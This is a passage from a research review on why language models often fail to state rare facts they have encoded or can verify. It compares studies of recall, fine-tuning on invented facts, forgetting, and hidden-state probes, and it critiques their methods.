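Newer models still state less about obscure entities, but how much less depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* asked models to list everything they knew about an entity, and another model compared the lists with facts drawn from Wikipedia and other web pages. The researchers divided entities into three groups by their number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each. The table gives the share of reference facts that each model stated.

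| Model | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 made more statements about popular entities, but these were only slightly more accurate. The sources supported 76% of its statements about the least popular group and 79% of those about the most popular. For DeepSeek, the supported share rose from 51% to 63%. Llama 4 Scout stated little about any group.

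The prompt may have produced part of this pattern. It told models to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones, so a model that followed it would cover less about obscure entities regardless of how much it had learned. Coverage also depends on how readily a model gives an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 stated 17% of the reference facts at its lowest reasoning setting and 31% at its highest, partly because it returned fewer empty lists at the highest setting.

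None of these entities was especially obscure either, as each had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. But *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which checked long answers for accuracy, found the same order in English. Every model it tested, including GPT-5, was most accurate on popular entities and least accurate on rare ones in every subject area.

### Separating storage from recall

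Calderon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether models have learned the rare facts they fail to state. They tested 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, each in several ways.

One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed in 1985 by three former members of the band Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had encoded the fact, the researchers gave it the text of the page up to the words "along with bassist" and had it continue the text. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question asking for the bassist's name.

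To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two were reverse questions that named Paterson and asked for the band. Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. If c answers to question q were correct and i were incorrect, the grade was:

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

The grade leaves out partial answers and non-answers. A fact counted as encoded if its grade was above 0.5 on *at least one* of the two completion tasks, and as known only if its grade was above 0.5 on *all four* plain questions. The recall rate is the share of encoded facts that also counted as known.

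The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, at first without letting them think before answering. They then compared facts from the least viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. The first two rows below are their results for Gemini-3-Pro, and the other rows are derived from those two.

| Gemini-3-Pro, without thinking | Least viewed fifth | Most viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
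| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled, as a share of encoded facts | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded and recalled, as a share of all facts | 59.8% | 84.2% |
| Encoded but not recalled, as a share of all facts | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| Not encoded | 5.5% | 0.5% |

By this measure, the gap is more than twice as large for rare facts, at about 35% of all facts against 15%. The ratio of encoded to recalled facts is also higher (1.58 against 1.18), so rare facts show the larger gap whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

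Most of the shortfall on rare facts comes from recall. Gemini-3-Pro recalled 24.4 percentage points fewer of the rare facts than of the popular ones. If it had recalled the rare facts it encoded at the same rate as the popular ones it encoded, it would have gained about 20 points. Encoding rare facts as often as popular ones, with no change in the recall rate, would have added only about 3.

However, among the facts the model failed to recall, it had encoded a larger share of the popular ones (about 97%) than of the rare ones (about 86%). An error about a famous entity is therefore slightly more likely to involve a fact the model had encoded, but such errors are much less common.

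### Smaller models

In ten of the 13 models, popular and rare facts differed more in recall than in encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma 3 models. The older account of the long tail still fits these models well, because many of the rare facts are not encoded in them, according to Calderon and colleagues' test.

The gap also changes with model size in the Gemma family. The table below covers all facts, both popular and rare, and its last two columns are derived from the published results.

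| Model, without thinking | Encoded | Encoded and recalled | Encoded but not recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 40.2% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 40.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 33.7% | 65% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 25.8% | 74% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. In support of this, the share of all facts that the Gemma models encoded but did not recall rose with size, then levelled off at about 40%. But the recall rate also rose with each increase in size, from 6% to 47%, so a larger Gemma model was much more likely to state a fact it had encoded. The number of unrecalled facts stayed high because the larger models also encoded many more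 facts.

A model can have a large absolute gap for rare facts only if it has encoded many of them, as Gemini-3-Pro apparently has.

### What thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues repeated the plain questions with thinking turned on. If rare facts are stored but hard to reach, extra computation before the answer might help the model recall them. Gemini-3-Pro's recall rate rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. This narrowed the gap between rare and popular facts from about 21 points to 12.5. Thinking narrowed the gap for eight of the 13 models, but not for GPT-4.1-mini or any of the Gemma models.

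Thinking recovers more rare facts than popular ones in total, but a smaller share of the rare facts that the model fails to recall without it. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 36.7% of the rare facts it had encoded and 15.4% of the popular ones. Thinking lowered these rates to 16.6% and 4.1%, recovering about 55% of the failures for rare facts and 73% for popular facts. Encoded rare facts were 2.4 times as likely as popular ones to go unrecalled without thinking, and about four times as likely with it.

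There is reasonable evidence that thinking helps models recall facts they have stored. In models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that the model could not otherwise recall, but less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. These models also gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts, so thinking did more than produce a wider variety of guesses. The Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent.

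Some recovered answers may still be inferences from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider this unlikely because no question required several steps, but a model can use several steps to answer a simple question. It might infer the venue of a band's first concert from the band's home city and the clubs there at the time.

### Could the test itself create the pattern?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four. These criteria raise the measured rate of encoding and lower that of knowledge, and the effect is stronger for rare facts.

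To see how strong it could be, suppose that completing a passage is no easier than answering a plain question. A model passes any one of the six tests with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1-(1-p)^2 \qquad\qquad P(\text{known}) = p^4$$

If p is 0.77 for rare facts and 0.93 for popular ones, the model will encode 94.7% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, almost exactly the figures for Gemini-3-Pro. But it will know only 35% of the rare facts and 75% of the popular ones. The two groups therefore differ by 5 points in encoding but 40 points in knowledge, even though completion and question answering are equally hard in this example.

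The tests are not independent, because a model that passes one often passes another. Gemini-3-Pro's actual difference in knowledge was 24 points, less than independence would produce. Still, a small difference in encoding and a large one in recall are not enough to show that rare facts are especially hard to access. It would be fairer to compare one completion task with one plain question that asks for the same answer.

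For 82.9% of encoded facts, GPT-5 passed both questions that asked for the same answer as the passage, but it met the strict rule of passing all four questions for only about 65%. Roughly half of its recall failures were therefore facts it could state in the usual direction. The remaining 17% of encoded facts are better evidence of a gap, since the model completed the passage but failed at least one plain question with the same answer.

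The reverse questions may also exaggerate the effect of popularity. Their answer is often the subject of the Wikipedia page, so the model has to produce an obscure name for the least viewed pages and a famous one for the most viewed. The comparison then mixes the popularity of the entity in the question with that of the answer. Calderon and colleagues report results by popularity and by direction, but not by both at once, so the size of the popularity effect for the ordinary questions alone is unclear.

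### Guessing from the passage

The passages, which average about 100 words, could also help a model guess facts it never learned. For example, a Scottish band's name, founding year and other members narrow down who its bassist might be. The researchers removed facts that looked easy to guess, but they did not measure how often a model can complete a passage about something it cannot have learned, such as an event after its training ended.

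Guessing could explain the whole result only if Gemini-3-Pro could correctly guess about 82% of the facts it had not learned, assuming that guessing works equally well for rare and popular facts. The correction for accidental hits in Tao and colleagues' study applies here too. If the model could guess half of the unlearned facts, its true encoding rates would be 89% for rare facts and 99% for popular ones. The recall rates would then be about 67% and 85%, still 18 points apart.

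That seems too high. Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B completed only 14.3% of the facts, including any it had learned. This isn't an upper limit for Gemini-3-Pro, because a stronger model can guess using much more general knowledge, but it does show that the passages seldom reveal the answer.

### What counts as rare

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, argues that whether a model knows a fact depends on how many training documents state it and attach it to the right name. It considers page views a better proxy for that number than sitelinks or citation counts. Page views are also well suited to comparing the top and bottom fifths, because they are most reliable for separating famous entities from obscure ones.

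Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure to show a stronger effect of popularity. This is plausible because random errors in grouping facts usually make the groups look more alike. But pages with few views may also differ in other ways, such as the relations they describe or the length of the names. The researchers checked that differences in answer type did not explain the effect of a question's direction, but they report no such check for popularity.

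The rare facts in this study are also not very rare. They come from the openings of Wikipedia pages, which developers generally include in training data and other websites often copy. The 94.5% encoding rate is therefore weak evidence about facts that appear in only one local newspaper or forum post. If models can verify a fact before they can state it, as Davidson and colleagues propose, the study's rare facts may be in the middle range where the gap is largest.

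*LUMOS* (2026) tested rarer entities, those that appear only once in a training corpus. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters picked the right answer from a list 54 to 68% of the time, against 25% by chance, but could not produce it reliably. This is evidence for a gap with very rare entities, though recognising an answer in a list is easier than completing a passage, and the test did not use a probe.

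### Studies that find less hidden knowledge in the long tail

An older study, *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024), found almost no connection with popularity. It tested Llama-2-7B-chat on over 30,000 prompts that asked for the same facts in different ways. A wrong or evasive answer counted as a mistake about a known fact if the model answered another wording correctly.

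They sorted about 200 of these failures by the page views of the subject over the previous year:

| Page views of the subject | Wrong entity | Uncertain reply | Irrelevant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 27 | 9 | 16 |
| Over 1 million | 28 | 9 | 14 |

The mix of failures was nearly the same in every group. But each group contained about 50 failures, so the table cannot show whether failures were more common for obscure subjects. To test this, Jiang and colleagues looked at facts they had in four different wordings, and found only slightly more failures for less viewed subjects. They describe the relation as not significant in their appendix.

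Their definition of a known fact may explain much of the difference from Calderon and colleagues, because it requires the model to have stated the fact at least once in reply to a short prompt. This excludes facts that the model can complete only when given a full passage, or that only a probe can detect, and these are the facts most likely to be rare and hidden. Several of the relations also have few possible answers, such as the continent of a place or a country's official language, so a lucky guess could make an unknown fact count as known. The result is good evidence that popularity has little to do with whether Llama-2 changes its answer when the wording changes, but much weaker evidence about facts the model never states.

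*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) is a more serious challenge. It examined wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%, and measured where the right answer's token ranked among the model's output scores. On PopQA, which contains many obscure entities, the median rank was 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The right token fell outside the top 100 in 35% of cases for Mistral and 19% for Qwen. On TriviaQA, which covers more common knowledge, this happened in less than 8.3% of cases. The paper concludes that the models have learned the common facts but lack many of the rare ones.

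This agrees with Tao and colleagues' figures, which imply that when a model answered wrongly, the right answer was more often among the top 100 tokens if the entity was well known. It does not directly contradict Calderon and colleagues, who tested larger models and asked how often models fail to state what they have encoded. A low output rank does not prove that a fact is missing, as the Volvo B58 example shows. PopQA and TriviaQA also differ in their relations and question wording, so popularity may not be the only reason for the difference in ranks.

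### Popularity and hidden states

No published study seems to compare a probe's ranking of candidate answers with a model's generated answers separately for popular and obscure entities. Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to look inside the network, but they did not report results by popularity. At the best layer for each relation, the right answer's first token ranked first in 31% of failures on average, compared with 78% of successes.

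*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* examines both hidden states and popularity, but it does not measure the gap. It groups LLaMA-3-8B's answers by the subject's page views. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct and 94% were mistakes with little connection to anything the model had learned about the subject. In the most popular group, 52% were correct and 34% were mistakes of this kind. Probes detect these mistakes most easily, so a probe could appear to work better on obscure entities only because their wrong answers are easier to spot.

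*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) divides entities into ten groups by popularity, adds invented ones for comparison, and tests whether a score from the model's hidden states rises with popularity. The paper describes this score as a measure of familiarity, not truth. According to *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, models come to recognise an entity long before they have reliable facts about it, so a strong internal response to an obscure name does not mean that the model has an answer that it fails to generate.

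Gekhman and colleagues' method could provide the missing evidence. Researchers would group their questions by popularity, train the probe on enough rare facts, and compare the probe's K with the best external score's K in each group.

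## How often must a fact be seen before a model can recognise it, and before it can state it?

Studies of real entities usually have to estimate exposure from page views or document counts. Davidson and colleagues instead taught models invented facts, which the models could not have seen before, and controlled how often each one appeared.

### Teaching models invented facts

The researchers used 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One of the facts is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, making 1,500 training sentences in all.

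The researchers then *fine-tuned* eight open models on these sentences, which means that they gave finished models some further training. They used a smaller and a larger version of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each *epoch*, or pass through the data, showed a model every fact ten times. After each epoch, the models faced three tasks:

- Generation: name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari.
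- Verification: judge whether Hoibalbali is the cure.
- Corrupted verification: reject a false pairing, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria.

None of these tasks appeared in the training sentences. The researchers asked each verification question in two ways, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a model gained nothing by always replying "true".

The false pairings are fairly easy to reject, because a model may already know how doctors treat malaria. The test also differs from K, which compares several answers to the same question.

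### Verification beyond guessing

A model that guesses "true" or "false" is right half the time, but it will almost never guess "Hoibalbali". A raw comparison would therefore show a gap of about 50 points before any training. To correct for this, let A be the share of right answers that the model accepts, R the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and α the share of proposed answers that are wrong. Davidson and colleagues define verification accuracy V, and verification beyond chance V′, as:

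$$V = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha R \qquad\qquad V' = V - \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

The subtracted term is the score of a model that always gives the more common verdict. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a model that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so a useful verifier has to beat 90%.

When half the proposals are wrong, V′ is 0 for guessing and 0.5 for perfect verification. Generation accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so V′ must be doubled before the two can be compared. This gives 2V − 1, which is the same as the earlier correction for accidental hits with c set to 50%.

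### Recognition comes first

In all eight models, the ability to judge an answer (verification) improved before the ability to produce one (generation). At some points verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero, so guessing cannot explain the order. The gap closed faster in the larger models and never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers normally use to track a model's progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

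Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification is easier because the model is given the answer and only has to choose between two replies. To generate the answer, it must pick every token of an unfamiliar name from its whole vocabulary.

The number of exposures needed differs between models and training methods. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers added invented facts to the original training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which test only recognition, rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper notes that studies of real text find much slower learning, possibly because they count documents that mention an entity without stating the fact.

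Varied exposure matters too. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeated statements of a fact with varied examples. After repetition, models often gave approximately right answers to questions that required using the fact, but their accuracy was 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. A fact that many websites copy word for word may therefore be harder for a model to state than the number of copies suggests.

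### Generation is forgotten first

Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia, starting either as soon as the models had learned the invented facts or 3, 6 or 12 epochs later. Generation collapsed, while verification fell more gradually and settled at a higher level. That level was higher in larger models and after longer training on the invented facts.

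Two facts that appear equally often in training can therefore have different gaps if one appeared only early and the other appeared again later. Rare facts presumably go longer between appearances, so forgetting is a second way that rarity could widen the gap. A model may once have been able to state a rare fact that it can now only recognise.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) suggests that learning new facts causes such forgetting. Accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts. The experiment tested only generated answers, so it can't show whether the model still recognised the facts it could no longer state.

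Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, tested how well a model could recognise and state real facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, then gave it general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, each in open and multiple-choice form. Accuracy on the open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

Much of that loss was stylistic. The researchers examined 300 questions that the original model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model did not. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format, and adding four examples to the prompt fixed 90% of the failures. Style is less likely to explain the results for invented facts, because Davidson and colleagues accepted any final answer that contained the right name.

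Chen and colleagues also did not find that fine-tuning consistently reduced accuracy more on obscure facts. Llama lost about 40% of its accuracy on PopQA, the more obscure set, and 32% on the full TriviaQA benchmark. But a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost only 10% on PopQA and 29% on TriviaQA.

### Superseded facts

In their third experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training on the new version alone. The models learned to state the new answer and effectively stopped giving the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a *multi-verse* state. The new sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news reports often lack one too.

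This reverses the usual gap. Suppose a fact has changed, and a model always states the new answer but accepts either the old or the new one when someone proposes it. Its generation accuracy is 100%, but if half the proposals are the old answer, its verification accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. For a changed fact, the model's own answer may therefore be a better guide than its judgement of someone else's.

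Models sometimes still generate an old answer after being updated with a new one. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave the outdated answer in 3.6 to 9.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, after a single update with a common fine-tuning method. The paper attributes such failures to a strong prior in favour of the old information. An invented fact that a model learned a few epochs ago is presumably easier to displace.

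Invented facts also have few competing answers, since nobody has written about other cures for Blue Striped Axzazari. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), researchers changed a model's answer to one question from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". Further training erased the change, but the model then answered "London". The paper reports that models often fall back on a more frequent word of a similar kind. Davidson and colleagues' experiments show that limited exposure can produce a gap even without a well-known competing answer, but they don't show how much of the gap for real facts comes from limited exposure and how much from competing answers.

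### Why the gap should peak in the middle

If a model needs to see a fact fewer times to verify it than to generate it, then as exposure increases, the fact passes through the three stages described earlier: the model can do neither, then only verify it, then do both. The gap is therefore small for facts seen very rarely or very often.

An invented example makes this clearer. Suppose the shares of facts that a model can verify and state after n appearances, with guessing removed, are:

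$$\text{verify}(n) = \frac{n^2}{n^2+30^2} \qquad\qquad \text{state}(n) = \frac{n^2}{n^2+120^2}$$

The model can then verify half the facts after 30 appearances and state half of them after 120.

| Appearances | Can verify | Can state | Difference in points | Share of verifiable facts it fails to state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 15 | 20.0% | 1.5% | 18.5 | 92% |
| 60 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 60.0 | 75% |
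| 240 | 98.5% | 80.0% | 18.5 | 19% |
| 960 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 | 1% |

The difference peaks at 60 appearances, so someone searching for hidden answers would find most of them among moderately rare facts. But the failure rate, meaning the chance that the model fails to state a fact it can verify, is highest for the rarest facts. Comparing only the most and least popular facts, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia pages, would miss the peak in the middle.

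The gap should peak at rarer facts as models grow. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve that depends on a model's size and how well its training data covers the topic. The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Larger models improved mainly on less common topics, so a large model may be able to state a fact that a small model can only verify.

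### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested closed models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families. They could not control these models' training data, so they chose three kinds of record with different amounts of coverage: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they sampled 100 prices, 50 games and 40 lottery draws. They made false versions by changing the price by up to 2%, the scores by 1 to 10 points, or two of the five winning numbers.

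The results followed the expected order. For older events, models could often verify a record but not state it, or could do neither. For recent events, they could usually do both well. They reached this level earliest for share prices and later for basketball scores, but never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, so V, the average of these two rates, is 84%. Correcting for guessing lowers V to 68%, which is 18 points above the 50% it stated correctly. If only one proposed score in ten were wrong, the model's accuracy in judging them would be about 81%, lower than the 90% it would get by accepting every score.

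Averages over all three kinds of record look very different. The last column below applies the correction for guessing to the published figures.

| Model | States the record | Accepts right version | Rejects false version | Verification accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | Below 0 |
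| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 34% |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap widens in smaller models, from 28 points in GPT 5.4 to 39 in GPT 5.4 Nano, but their comparison does not correct for correct guesses made by chance. With that correction, the average gap is within about two points of zero for GPT 5.4 and all three Gemini models, and negative for Mini and Nano. The correction is rough because it assumes that a model picks evenly among the options when it cannot recognise the fact, and Nano scores below chance. Still, these results support a real gap at intermediate coverage and little or none on average.

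Refusals also lowered some generation scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the GPT 5.4 models refused more often when asked to state records they were likely to get wrong, but no model refused to verify a record.

Numerical records also differ from facts about people or companies. To state a score, a model needs both numbers exactly, but it can reject a false score if it remembers only who won. A basketball score also has no well-known wrong answer, as Seattle is for the capital of Washington, which is Olympia. The year of an event is an imperfect measure of exposure, since the order of the training data could also affect what a model retains.

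More reasoning did not help the models state these records. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left its generation accuracy at 45%. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking improved recall, but they compared it with no thinking, so the first few steps may provide most of the benefit.

### Biases on well-covered facts

GPT 5.4 accepted correct versions more often than it rejected false ones, and medium effort widened the gap from 18 to 29 points. Even on share prices, where GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate, both accepted the same false price 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Some false prices may have been very close to the real one.

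Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song chart, to look for traces of superseded answers in language models. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a given week. The false versions named either a random top-ten song or the song that had held that rank in a nearby week. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting a false version were about 40% lower with a song from a nearby week than with a random one. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks.

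The researchers see this as a natural version of the multi-verse state. But a song that was third last week is probably near third this week, so a model with only a rough memory of the chart would make the same mistakes. GPT 5.4 confused a week with earlier weeks more often than with later ones, which fits leftover knowledge somewhat better than a rough memory does, but Gemini 3 Flash did not.

### A study that found no gap

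In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen-2 models, had each model judge its own answers, and kept those it rated most likely to be correct. They defined the gap as the improvement in accuracy from this filtering, and found almost no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Gain from keeping the top-rated answers | Gain from a fixed cut-off of 0.8 |
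|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.87% | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |
| 7B | 29.09% | 0.79 points | −0.05 points |
| 72B | 41.45% | 0.28 points | −0.05 points |

Song and colleagues suggest that a model can state a fact if it has learned it, and that verification adds little.

Davidson and colleagues reply that the models may have seen these facts often enough for both abilities to converge. That is hard to reconcile with even the largest model answering wrongly more than half the time. Perhaps the models instead learned some of the facts well and most of the others not at all.

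The difference in method is a better explanation. Filtering can help only if the right answer is among the samples, so Song and colleagues' measure misses any fact that a model can recognise but never states. Gekhman and colleagues found the same limit with their probe, which improved accuracy far more once they added right answers that were missing from the samples. The wrong answers in Song and colleagues' study were also the model's own mistakes, which are probably harder for it to reject than a false answer supplied by a researcher.

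### Spoken verdicts and hidden states

Davidson and colleagues measured verification from the models' written verdicts, and a probe might detect a fact earlier or later. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found a case where the probe succeeded later. They trained a one-layer model on pairs of invented statements. In nearly every pair both statements were true, and in the rest both were random. Within 1,000 training batches, the model completed over 99% of the true statements correctly, but a linear probe could separate true from false statements only after about 7,500 batches. The order was the same in small models trained on sentences about real people and places.

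Those models learned to generate facts before they developed a readable signal of truth, whereas the rarity explanation requires the reverse order. But they had to learn the difference between true and false from scratch. The models that Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned had already finished their main training, so they may have needed to learn only the new fact. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their model as a proof of concept and do not expect large models to work in exactly this way.

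In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on questions about invented people until it correctly answered all 384 training questions in a sample. A classifier used the model's hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the requested information had appeared in the fine-tuning data, had not appeared, or was a mixture of the two. The classifier was right 67 to 69% of the time, so it detected exposure much less reliably than the model recalled what it had seen. Because the classifier received only the question, this result does not show whether the hidden states would rank the right answer above a wrong one.

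## Do hard-to-guess relations and hard questions show larger gaps?

Two facts that appear equally often in training can differ in how easy they are to guess. A model that has learned nothing about a footballer may still name the right position, because there are few to choose from, but it will almost never guess the right spouse. Lucky guesses can inflate the accuracy of both generated answers and internal scores, so they affect the size of the measured gap.

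### Which relations give a clean test?

Gekhman and colleagues sorted the 24 relations in EntityQuestions by two criteria. A relation is easy to guess if it has few possible objects and many subjects share the same one, so that naming a common object is often correct. A relation is well defined if each question has a single, specific answer.

| | Well defined | Loosely defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to guess** | Spouse, manufacturer, record label, author, child | Founder, owner, creator, performer, location (two relations), headquarters, birthplace, place of death, place of education, place of founding, what someone is famous for |
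| **Easy to guess** | Profession, type of music, country of location, country of origin, capital, language, playing position | None |

Guessing shrinks the measured gap. Suppose an internal score orders every pair of answers correctly for a share i of the facts, and the best external score does so for a smaller share e. On all other facts, each score relies on guesswork, which orders a share c of the pairs correctly. The difference in average K is then:

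$$\big[i + (1-i)c\big] - \big[e + (1-e)c\big] = (i-e)(1-c)$$

Suppose i is 60% and e is 40%, so 20% of facts are hidden. If guessing is no better than chance, c is 0.5 and the two values of K are 0.80 and 0.70, a relative gap of 14%. If favouring common answers orders 80% of the pairs correctly, c is 0.8 and the values are 0.92 and 0.88, so the relative gap falls to about 5% even though the same facts are hidden.

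When a relation is easy to guess, a model will also rarely miss the right answer in every sample. A model that picked at random among 200 countries would have a more than 99% chance of naming the right one at least once in 1,000 samples.

Loosely defined relations make answers hard to grade. "Manhattan", "New York City" and "the United States" are all reasonable answers to "Where is the Empire State Building?" If the reference answer is "New York City" and the judge rejects "Manhattan", a true answer counts as an error. A probe that scores "New York City" above "Manhattan" then seems to reveal knowledge missing from the model's generated answer. Ownership questions pose a similar problem, because the owner may be a person or a company.

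Gekhman and colleagues therefore tested only spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. The child relation also met both criteria, but they left it out to save computing time and because answering questions about it often depends on knowing the spouse. They also dropped questions with more than one reference answer.

Some of these relations were still harder to grade than others. The researchers checked 1,080 of the judge model's verdicts by hand and weighted the results to match the full data. They estimated that the judge was right about all the record labels it marked correct, but only 96% of the spouses, 94% of the authors and 91% of the manufacturers. K\* is sensitive to labelling errors, so it is least reliable for manufacturers. Simple text matching would have been much worse, finding only 19% of the correct manufacturers and 40% of the correct record labels.

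### Differences between models and relations

The probe's lead over the best external score was statistically significant for every relation in every model, so the result does not depend on any single relation. Early experiments with a separate probe for each relation led to similar conclusions.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. The average relative gap in K was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. A smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, which used 200 samples per question, gave 12.5%. Llama's gaps on the four relations are all above zero, so if 14% is their simple average, the largest is below 56%, which is less than Gemma's average.

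Part of the difference between models could come from the prompts, which allowed "None" as an answer for Llama and Mistral but not for Gemma. But Mistral's gap was more than three times as large as Llama's, even though both received the same prompt.

The choice of model has a well-documented effect on the gap, but the effect of the relation is much less clear, because averages by model hide any differences between relations. Four relations are also too few to show which types have the largest gaps in general. All four are hard to guess, so there is no easy-to-guess relation to compare them with. Later work has not supplied this comparison. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), which studies how reasoning helps models retrieve facts, uses the same four relations.

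### Probes for other relations, dates and numbers

Several studies have used probes on a wider range of facts, but most do not compare the results with generated answers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted a separate probe for each relation in five categories of entity. In all five models it tested, the hidden state for the subject's name contained a signal for the first token of the right answer. The facts came from Anthropic's Claude, which was told to skip any it was unsure about, so the set probably contains few hard ones.

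*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise which relation was involved, not which answer was right. The probes' precision was related to the range of objects a relation can take and to how well connected its entities were. If the same holds for probes for correct answers, a relation could show a small gap merely because the probe works poorly on it.

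*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of people born in the twentieth century and tested whether changing the hidden state along the probe's direction also changed the model's output. A probe can predict a birth year accurately and still fail this test, so reading a fact from a hidden state does not prove that the model uses that information to answer.

The most useful comparison comes from economic statistics. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave language models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared the number the language model wrote with an estimate from a linear model trained on its hidden states. The data covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 US companies, and regions of Britain, Germany and the European Union, with 7 to 13 variables for each. For tests on counties,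 they trained the linear model only on counties in other states.

Accuracy here means rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the counties in exactly the right order. For common statistics such as population and the unemployment rate, the written answers were at least as accurate as the linear model's estimates. The linear model did much better on less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue or the number of government employees in a German district. Its advantage was larger where the written answers were less accurate. For Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the advantage averaged 16 points on the county and company data.

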